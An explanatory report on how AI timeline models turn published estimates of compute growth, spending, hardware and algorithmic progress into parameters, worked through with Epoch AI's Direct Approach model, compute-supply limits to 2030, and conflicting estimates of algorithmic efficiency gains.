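# Using published empirical estimates to set the parameters of AI timeline models

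## What a timeline model is and which numbers it needs

An AI timeline model is a calculation that estimates when AI will reach some level of capability, such as writing all the software a company needs or doing nearly all the mental work that people now do for pay. The result is a date, or a range of dates with probabilities attached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers models alongside other ways of getting such dates, including expert surveys, prediction markets and written scenarios. Unlike a survey respondent, a modeller has to write down each number that goes into the calculation, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the date changes. These numbers are the model's parameters. Two people who agree on every equation can still get dates many years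 apart because they took one parameter from different sources.

The best-known models are based on computing power, or compute. Developers train an AI system by running a large calculation on thousands of chips, and they measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog's retrospective on one early forecast. More compute has kept producing more capable systems. A forecaster can therefore replace the vague question of when AI will do some job with two questions that have numerical answers: how much compute would it take to train a system that can do the job, and when will some developer have that much? Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, based a 2020 report on these two questions, and several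 later modellers have used the same approach.

### Effective compute

Raw compute doesn't capture all progress, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^26 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, argues that much of this gain may come from better training data, which makes the name a little misleading.

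A single multiplier is also a simplification, since it implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The essay describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that save a larger proportion of compute as training runs grow. Algorithmic progress would then slow down if compute growth did, though most timeline models treat the two as separate inputs.

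### From a gap to a date

In its simplest form the model needs a requirement (the effective compute at which the modeller expects the capability), a starting point (the effective compute of today's largest training run) and a growth rate. Divide the requirement by the starting point and the result is the gap. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

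where ln is the natural logarithm. A millionfold gap takes 12.6 years to close at 3 times a year, and 6 years at 10 times a year.

| Gap | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.6 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 100,000,000-fold | 16.8 years | 8 years | 4.7 years |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by the same amount however far off the goal is, about two years if growth is threefold a year and one year if it is tenfold. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion, so its effect is larger when the goal is further off. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore move the date more than a large error in the requirement.

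Growth itself is a product:

yearly growth in effective compute = growth in spending × improvement in compute per dollar × growth in training length × algorithmic progress

Each term is a yearly factor, so a rise of 40% enters as 1.4. Using Epoch AI's measurements for the years after 2020, Astral Codex Ten multiplies the first three terms to get 3.6, then multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

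A modeller who uses a published cost trend in this formula and then adds a trend in training length counts the same growth twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which accounts for all the growth in compute without a separate term for longer training. The cost figure probably includes longer training already, because a run that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long costs about twice as much. The length term belongs in the formula only when "spending" means money put into chips and data centres. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), another Open Philanthropy report,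 needs only three factors because it measures spending on compute in the largest run.

Modellers often work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because they can then add growth factors instead of multiplying them. Growth of 0.4 OOM a year means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. Davidson estimates a gap of 4 OOMs between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. At an average speed of about 0.5 OOM a year, closing that gap takes 8 years.

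If physical compute still grows 5 times a year and the gap is still a millionfold, the wait depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The best guess for that rate in Epoch AI's essay is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The wait is 6 years at the low end of the range, 3.5 at the best guess and 2.5 at the high end. Choosing a different value for this one parameter, even within one person's range, can therefore more than double the wait.

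Working models add probability distributions and ceilings to this basic calculation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* runs the calculation many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. In each run it multiplies algorithmic efficiency, dollars invested and FLOP per dollar, and finds the first year in which the product exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by 2040, for example, is the share of runs that reach the requirement by 2040. The model also caps spending at a fixed share of world output and limits how far algorithms can improve, so it needs values for both ceilings.

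### Models that track capability, and models with a feedback loop

A second kind of model extrapolates a direct measure of what AI can do, usually the time horizon tracked by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The arithmetic is the same, with a threshold horizon as the requirement and a doubling time as the growth rate, and the threshold is again hard to set. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one forecaster wonders whether automating a leading company's coding would require a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at the recent pace of roughly four months per doubling. Compute still matters in this kind of model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute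 Slowdowns* (2025) derives a relationship between the growth of time horizons and the growth of compute spending on research and development, which a modeller can use to adjust the horizon trend if spending slows.

In the third kind, AI speeds up its own development, so the model calculates the growth rate instead of taking it as an input. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a rising share of research on algorithms and chips. The 4-OOM crossing takes about 12 years with human effort alone and a fuller set of bottlenecks than in the 8-year sum, but about 5 years with automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models feedback through the economy. AI does more of the work, output rises, and part of the extra output is invested in chips and research. In such models, the growth rate of software efficiency rises with research spending raised to one exponent and falls with the efficiency already achieved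 raised to another. With the exponents derived in the appendix, 0.14 and 0.32, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 20%. So a model with feedback replaces one growth rate, which a modeller might be able to look up, with exponents that are much harder to observe.

### Where the numbers come from

A parameter's value can come from data, from people's judgement, from another model or from the author's own guess. Epoch AI's interactive model uses all four. Its baseline for algorithmic progress, 0.4 OOM a year, comes from a statistical study of computer vision. The multiplier that converts progress in vision into progress toward transformative AI comes from an internal poll of researchers. The growth of world output, 1.9% a year, comes from an OECD projection to 2060, though the wide interval around it (0.4% to 4.75%)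 appears to be Epoch's own. The developers "tentatively put" the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on a single training run between 0.0137% and 1.46%.

The source of a parameter's value can also change. Until July 2023, the developers of the same model took its rate of algorithmic progress from an internal poll, which gave an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. They then replaced the poll with the vision study. This was an improvement, but the rate still depends partly on opinion, because the model multiplies a measurement from image recognition by a judgement about how well image recognition represents everything else.

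People tend to confuse whether a number is external with whether it is empirical. Both are virtues. A number is external if someone other than the modeller produced it, or if it came from work done for another purpose. It is empirical if it rests on measurements of the thing in question, and it can have either virtue without the other.

Surveys are the clearest example of external numbers that nobody measured. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports forecasts from a tournament for some of the inputs to Cotra's model. A modeller who uses these forecasts no longer chooses the value, but they are opinions about future prices and spending, and opinions can change with the wording of the question. For example, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full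 automation of labour was 2116. Values borrowed from other models can also be external without being measured. Davidson reuses Cotra's probability distribution for the requirement, which makes it external to Davidson's model but no more empirical than it was in Cotra's. Several models may take a number from the same source, so their agreement on it is only weak evidence that it is right.

In the reverse case, the modeller's own data work produces a measurement that is not external. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes its time horizon data from METR but constructs its own series for OpenAI's research compute, starting from the tax forms that OpenAI files as a nonprofit. That series is not external because the people who chose how to build it also made the forecast that depends on it. The vision study is a borderline case. Ege Erdil, one of its two authors, was on the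 Epoch AI team, but the study was a separate piece of work on the history of computer vision, so it counts as external under the second half of the definition.

### What anyone can measure

Estimates of spending and hardware are the most reliable because chips have prices and published speeds. *GATE* starts from one Nvidia H100, which costs about $40,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, and gets roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar over a year of use. Analysts can also estimate shipments. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, with about twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But a yearly growth rate can hide uneven progress. Epoch AI notes that the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly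 doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A modeller who had fitted a trend in early 2024 would have got a very different parameter from the same kind of data.

Past efficiency gains can be measured only indirectly. An analyst needs the training compute, capability and release date of many systems, and companies often don't disclose the training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* fits a statistical model to such data and estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions. All these measurements also describe the past, whereas a timeline model needs future growth rates, and projecting those requires judgement even when the historical figure is excellent.

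The training compute requirement can't be measured directly, because nobody has yet trained the system being modelled. Cotra estimated it from biological analogies. According to Epoch AI's summary of that report, counting the computation a human brain performs while growing up gives a median of about 10^28 FLOP, while counting that of every nervous system in evolutionary history gives about 10^41. Even if compute grew tenfold every year, it would take thirteen years to get from the lower estimate to the higher one. Cotra's weights on the different analogies were judgements that no dataset could have supplied.

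The effect of automated research is just as hard to estimate, though evidence has started to appear. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. That suggests programmers are getting more done, but a feedback model needs an estimate of how much faster algorithms improve when AI does a given share of the research, which a count of code contributions does not provide.

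## How a published estimate becomes a model parameter

Analysts who publish growth rates for chip sales or image classifiers usually do so for purposes other than timeline modelling. The published figure may measure a slightly different quantity from the one the modeller needs, in different units. It also tends to be a best guess with an interval, whereas a simulation needs a complete probability distribution. Converting the figure into a model parameter takes several small steps, and nearly all of them involve some choice.

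### Matching the quantity

The modeller first collects published values, preferably from sources that give their data, period and uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of 1.8x to 5.3x per year for existing estimates of algorithmic progress. The modeller must then check what each source measured.

Some published estimates need only a simple correction. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* required an estimate of growth in the number of AI chips produced. The chipmaker TSMC had forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year, which Epoch lowered to about 35% for the number of chips to account for rising prices. It adjusted a 70% forecast from AMD, another chip company, to 60% in the same way.

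Other mismatches have no simple correction. A model of the largest training runs needs the growth rate of spending on those runs. For its Direct Approach model, Epoch AI first used the trend among the largest runs, which gave 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs in its dataset, which gave 146% to 246%. The first sample was closer to what the model represents, but Epoch judged the second a sounder basis. At the middle of each range, spending takes about 15 years to grow a thousandfold under the first trend and six and a half under the second.

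### Converting the units

Analysts report growth as yearly factors, percentages, doubling times or OOMs. Two formulas cover most conversions:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling or halving time in months)

OOMs a year = log10(yearly factor)

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months, algorithmic progress is 2^0.75, or 1.68 times a year.

| Published figure | Yearly factor | OOMs a year | Doubling or halving time |
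|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | 1.68 | 0.23 | 16 months |
| 0.4 OOM a year | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Growth of 146% a year | 2.46 | 0.39 | 9.2 months |
| 4 times a year | 4 | 0.60 | 6 months |

Percentages cause most of the mistakes. Growth of 146% means multiplying by 2.46, and a modeller who enters 1.46 loses more than half of the growth in orders of magnitude. The same change also gives different percentages for a quantity and its inverse. If the compute requirement halves every 16 months, it falls by 40% a year, while efficiency, its inverse, rises by 68%.

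### From an interval to a distribution

Many parameters can't be negative and have a long upper tail, so modellers often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. An 80% interval is enough to fit one:

mu = (ln low + ln high) / 2

sigma = (ln high − ln low) / 2.56

Here mu and sigma are the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm, and the quantity's median is e^mu. The middle 80% of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so sigma is the difference between the logarithms of an 80% interval's endpoints divided by 2.56. For a 90% interval the divisor is 3.29, so treating a 90% interval as an 80% one makes the distribution too wide.

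In the computer vision study behind Epoch's baseline for algorithmic progress, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. For that interval, the formulas give a mu of −0.83, a sigma of 0.45 and a median of 0.435. The median is higher than the published 0.4 because the interval is lopsided around 0.4 even on a logarithmic scale. The modeller can keep the interval and accept the higher median, or keep 0.4 as the median and change one end of the interval.

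A third option is a more flexible distribution. In the study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI used the metalog, a family of curves that can pass through chosen 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

The choice of scale also matters. A modeller might instead fit the lognormal to the yearly factor, which runs from 1.75 to 5.96. This is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution to the OOMs, and it gives a median of 0.51 OOM a year. The three medians, all derived from the same line of one paper, imply algorithmic gains of 4.0, 4.35 and 5.1 OOMs over ten years. Expressed as a multiplier, the largest gain is more than ten times the smallest.

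None of these fits allows for a change in trend, so a modeller who wants to include one has to widen the interval by judgement.

### Correlation and simulation

If two parameters tend to be high together, drawing them independently makes the forecast's range too narrow. Suppose two growth rates each have a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.14 if they are independent, 0.17 if their correlation is 0.5 and 0.08 if it is −0.7. After ten years, the standard deviation of total growth is 1.4, 1.7 or 0.8 OOMs.

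Epoch AI set correlations between parameters by reasoning about causes. It gave the growth of data-centre power and the growth of chip production a rank correlation of 0.5, since a company that invests heavily in chips will also invest in electricity for them. It gave training length and improvement in chip efficiency a correlation of −0.7, because developers have less reason to cut a run short when better chips are slow to arrive. The program applies these correlations using a Gaussian copula. It draws a set of correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and takes the corresponding parameter's value at that percentile. This correlates the parameters without changing their individual distributions.

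The modeller then runs the calculation thousands of times with new draws, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. With 10,000 runs, a probability near 50% has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

The spread of a model's results depends heavily on how often the program draws a growth rate. In the Direct Approach model, each run draws a rate once and keeps it for every year. If the rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs a year, total growth after ten years has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. If the program drew a new rate each year, high and low years would largely cancel, and the standard deviation would be only about 0.6 OOMs. A single draw is better when the modeller doesn't know the long-run rate, and yearly draws are better when that rate is known but growth fluctuates around it.

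### How the Direct Approach sets the compute requirement

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) uses all of these steps. Its requirement comes from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts how a model's errors fall as it grows. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the law gives the lowest loss that any compute budget can buy.

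A model's loss doesn't show whether it can do a scientist's job. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) connected the two by imagining a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a human expert or the model wrote it. If the judge needs a very long text to decide, the model must be imitating the expert well. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert.

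The gap between L and E determines how much text the judge needs. For a judge who reasons perfectly, each token adds L − E on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. Stopping at 90% confidence means stopping at odds of 9 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.2. Since the judge ends up at the wrong answer one time in ten, the average is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. Human judges are slower, so the formula also needs a slowdown factor:

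tokens needed = slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

The modeller must now choose how many tokens a transformative model should be able to produce before an expert can tell its text from a human's. Epoch related this threshold to the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, and an internal staff poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. A poll also informed the slowdown factor, which is how many times more tokens an expert needs than a perfect judge, and its median was 53. The geometric midpoint of the token range is about 21,000, so a perfect judge would need roughly 400 tokens, and the model's loss must come within 0.0044 of its floor. According to the scaling law, that takes about 10^35 FLOP.

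With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute requirement rises with the 6.5th power of the token threshold. Multiplying the threshold by ten or dividing the slowdown factor by ten adds 6.5 OOMs to the requirement. The polled range for the threshold alone covers 13 OOMs of compute. The scaling law comes from hundreds of experiments, but the requirement's position on the curve depends on two opinions.

Even the method of averaging those opinions matters. Barnett and Besiroglu combined staff estimates using an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever seemed more appropriate. If one person answered 2,000 tokens and another 222,000, the arithmetic mean would be 112,000 and the geometric mean 21,000. The resulting requirements would differ by nearly 5 orders of magnitude.

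The result is an upper bound, because a system can be highly competent without resembling a human, such as a program that plays excellent Go in a style no human would use. Epoch AI therefore moved the distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which reduces a requirement of 10^35 to about 10^32. Epoch also lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10^25, since runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

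### The other inputs, measured and elicited

Epoch polled its staff on a "domain transfer multiplier", which converts progress in vision into progress towards transformative AI. In the model's written specification, the multiplier has a median of 0.66 and an 80% interval of 0.36 to 1.24, so the staff mostly expected slower progress than in vision. It reduces the measured rate from 0.4 OOM a year (a factor of 2.5) to 0.27 (a factor of 1.8). With the lognormal fitted above, the poll accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in the logarithm of the final rate.

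Spending starts at $61 million for the largest training run of 2023, a figure Epoch derived from a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. It then grows at the rate from Cottier (2023), a study of training costs, until it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is a guessed share of world output, which in 2023 corresponded to between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion for a single run.

The hardware part of the model starts from a projection of chip speeds by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), to which Epoch added a rate of gains from more specialised chips, taken from a poll. The model also needs each chip's price and working life. Epoch set the price at $5,000 so that the formula would give 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, in line with what developers were getting. Replacing it with the market price of a leading chip, which was several times higher, would make the model less accurate because the other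 terms were tuned to a $5,000 price.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | Measured, on internet text |
| Token threshold | 2,000 to 222,000 | Elicited from staff |
| Slowdown of human judges | Median 53 | Elicited from staff |
| Reduction of the upper bound | 5/7 of the distance from 10^25 FLOP | Authors' judgement |
| Baseline algorithmic progress | 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year | Measured, in computer vision |
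| Domain transfer multiplier | Median 0.66 | Elicited from staff |
| Limit on algorithmic gains | Median about 5 OOMs | Elicited from staff |
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | $61 million | Estimate based on a guess |
| Growth in spending | 146% to 246% a year | Measured |
| Growth in world output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | OECD projection, with Epoch's interval |
| Largest share of world output | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Authors' judgement |
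| Speed of leading chips | Rising trend | Measured, then projected |
| Gains from specialised chips | Median 0.1 OOM a year | Elicited from staff |

In a rough calculation with middle values, the largest run of 2023 comes to $61 million × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If spending grows by a factor of 2.9 a year, compute per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.9, effective compute grows by about 0.9 OOM a year and reaches 10^32 FLOP in about seven and a half years. The full simulation adds the ceilings and the spread of every input. Its median arrival year for transformative AI is 2029, with a probability of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

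Epoch AI warns against taking these figures as its authors' "all-things-considered views" on when transformative AI will arrive. The figures show what follows if the listed trends continue and the elicited values are about right. Epoch also notes that this kind of model can overstate the probability of very late dates, because it leaves out economic feedback that might make transformative AI arrive sooner.

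*Now THIS is forecasting*, a walkthrough of the model by the research group Convergence Analysis, tested how much the elicited values matter. The median at the time was 2033. Raising the token threshold tenfold moved it to 2057. Changing the 80% interval for the slowdown from 6.6–433 to 2–5, which assumes much sharper human judges, moved it to 2076. Changes in the opposite direction had less effect, because the model assumes that transformative AI has not arrived and the median could hardly come any sooner.

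### Keeping track of sources and dates

One advantage of external inputs is that someone can replace them when better figures appear, but only if the modeller has recorded the source and date of each value. Epoch keeps a dated list of changes to the Direct Approach. For example, the model's interval for algorithmic progress went from 0.35–0.75 to 0.21–0.65 and then to 0.244–0.775 over three months in 2023.

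The written specification is out of date. It still lists the first of those intervals, as a bell curve centred on 0.55, and the older spending growth figures. It also gives 306 for the constant A in the scaling law, whereas Convergence Analysis lists DeepMind's value as 406. This difference changes the compute requirement by a factor of only about 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But a reader who rebuilt the model from the specification would unknowingly use several outdated or wrong values.

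In 2024, Epoch researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law fit from the published graphs and got different constants. Convergence Analysis put the new constants into an earlier version of the model, a Python notebook with somewhat different settings. Correcting this one measured input, with all the opinion-based inputs unchanged, lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

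A more basic problem is that developers now get much of their progress from a stage of training that the scaling law doesn't cover. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

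The upper bound from the Direct Approach could still hold, since a model that matched expert writing perfectly would be competent. But if reinforcement learning makes systems competent long before they reach the required loss, the bound is further above the true requirement, and the 5/7 reduction may be much too small.

New loss data don't solve this, and they don't fit directly into the formula. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss of the company's models on its own collection of text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8. The Direct Approach needs the difference between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss on the same text. DeepMind's estimate of the lowest possible loss, 1.69, doesn't apply here because it is for different text.

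### Forecasting the supply of compute

A forecast of compute alone doesn't need an estimate of how much compute transformative AI would require, so it avoids the inputs that dominate the Direct Approach. Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, which would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow: electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays that build up as chips wait for one another.

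The electricity estimate depends heavily on figures from outside the AI field. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, a figure Epoch checked against counts by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. Goldman Sachs, an electricity research institute and two Virginia utilities all expected growth of about 10% to 17% a year. At 15%, capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030. If uses other than AI grew 8% a year, they would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run, or 8 GW.

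To convert power into training compute, Epoch used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts of power. Epoch expected the same power to support 24 times as much training compute by 2030, because more efficient chips would multiply it by 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer runs by 3. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need about 6 GW, which is within the 8 GW available.

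This estimate is fragile because it depends on a subtraction. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, it would reach 71 GW, and AI would get about 12 GW instead of 30. That change in growth is well within the range of the outside forecasts. Epoch's own range for the power available to one run is 2 to 45 GW.

Chip production would allow a larger training run, about 9 × 10^29 FLOP in the median case, so Epoch expected electricity to be the first limit developers hit. But when several uncertain limits apply, the lowest tends to fall below each of their medians. If two independent limits have the same median, the chance that both are above it is one in four. Positive correlation between the limits raises that chance, which is another reason to model it.

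Epoch AI has also forecast how many notable models will exceed given compute thresholds, which matters for laws that use such thresholds. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then projects the number of notable models and assigns them amounts of compute below that of the largest run, following the distribution from 2010 to 2024 and adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier. The median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

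Epoch used one dataset to set three values for the number of notable models released in 2030. Its median scenario uses 162, which assumes growth of 18% a year, the rate since 2010. Its conservative scenario uses 68, which comes from a straight line that fits the same history slightly better than constant percentage growth does. Its aggressive scenario uses 310, which comes from leaving out the years after 2021 on the theory that the recent fall in numbers reflects late reporting.

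Epoch also asked 13 staff members to forecast investment and the number of models near the frontier, and the paths it chose roughly matched their average forecasts. The first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity, so Epoch cut the median scenario's investment in the largest training run of 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Each input had seemed reasonable by itself, but Epoch found the problem by checking the combined result against an external figure.

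Several inputs to these forecasts now have newer values. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its measurements, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is within the range assumed in the 2030 study, which had the number of chips growing 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each growing 44%, or a combined factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Newer figures for how computing power is split look less favourable to the forecasts. Epoch AI's later work on electricity puts training, experiments and serving users at roughly a third each. If a company could devote only a third of its capacity to one run, instead of 80%, the 8 GW in the earlier calculation would fall to about 3 GW.

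Forecasters also need to watch the share of the world's AI compute that goes to leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of it in 2025. Their compute has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share, and Epoch AI expects this to continue for now. If their compute grew 4 times a year while the world's grew 2.5 times, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole supply in about three years. A forecaster would have to replace the developers' own growth rate with that of chip production well before then.

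The compute of individual models is uncertain too, because most developers keep it secret. Epoch AI finds models above 10^25 FLOP partly by looking for benchmark scores that match those of models known to have used that much, and then estimates their compute. More efficient training makes these scores a less reliable guide to compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they would not count towards the 30 that Epoch had forecast.

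## When published estimates of the same quantity disagree

A modeller who looks up the rate of algorithmic progress has to choose between sources, because published estimates range from less than 1.4x a year to 60x a year. If training compute grows 5x a year, a millionfold gain in effective compute takes more than seven years at the low end and under two and a half at the high end.

Several of the estimates would differ even with better data and no mistakes, because the studies held different things fixed and compared different kinds of model.

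### What each study measured

Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, measured the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra's 2020 forecast drew on this result, but the result is now old and concerns a different kind of AI from today's leading systems.

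Ho and colleagues (2024), mostly at Epoch AI, did something similar for language models. They collected more than 200 test results for models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each token of training text counts for more over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year.

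This result appears in several places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. Epoch AI's range of 1.8 to 5.3 times for "existing estimates", quoted in the previous section, equals an interval of 5 to 14 months expressed as yearly factors. A modeller who found all three might conclude that three sources agreed, when there was probably only one.

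In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the gain. The 2024 trend implies a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one innovation at a time and measure how much efficiency is lost. At small scale, the innovations they tested left a gap of at least 290-fold between the improvement they could explain and the trend. Most of the gap closed once they allowed for gains that grow with the size of the training run. At 2023 compute levels, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Of this, a better balance between model size and training text contributed 3.7-fold, and changes that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6-fold. That leaves about 350-fold for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

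For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to better hardware. The same decade of research therefore gives a rate of 2.25 times a year for large runs and possibly as little as 1.35 times a year for very small ones.

In another 2025 paper, *Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running a finished model of a given quality. They used only open models, whose weights anyone can download, so that competition between sellers wouldn't distort the prices, and they divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about a factor of 3 per year.

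Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone study of December 2025, which gave the estimate of about 6 times a year, starts from benchmark scores. It treats a score as depending on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models connect their tests. An analyst with such a scale can calculate

algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) = points gained per year at fixed compute / points gained per tenfold increase in compute

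If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 10 points, and a year of better methods 7.8 points, progress would be 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 6. An appendix to the study also compares equally capable models directly. Those estimates range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and Epoch AI considers them unreliable.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through these records. The median slope is 16× per year. An average that weights the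 levels subjectively gives 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or about 60×.

| Study | Compute or cost needed for | Period | Yearly factor | Wait for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 6.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | A given loss on text | 2012–2023 | 3 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, ablations | The same, adding up known inventions | Decade to 2023 | 1.35 (small runs) to 2.25 (large) | 7.2 to 5.7 years |
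| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running a model of given quality | Recent open models | 3 | Doesn't apply to training |
| Epoch AI, Rosetta Stone | A given level across many benchmarks | Recent years | 6 | 4.1 years |
| MIRI | Catching up to a level already reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 3.2 to 2.4 years |

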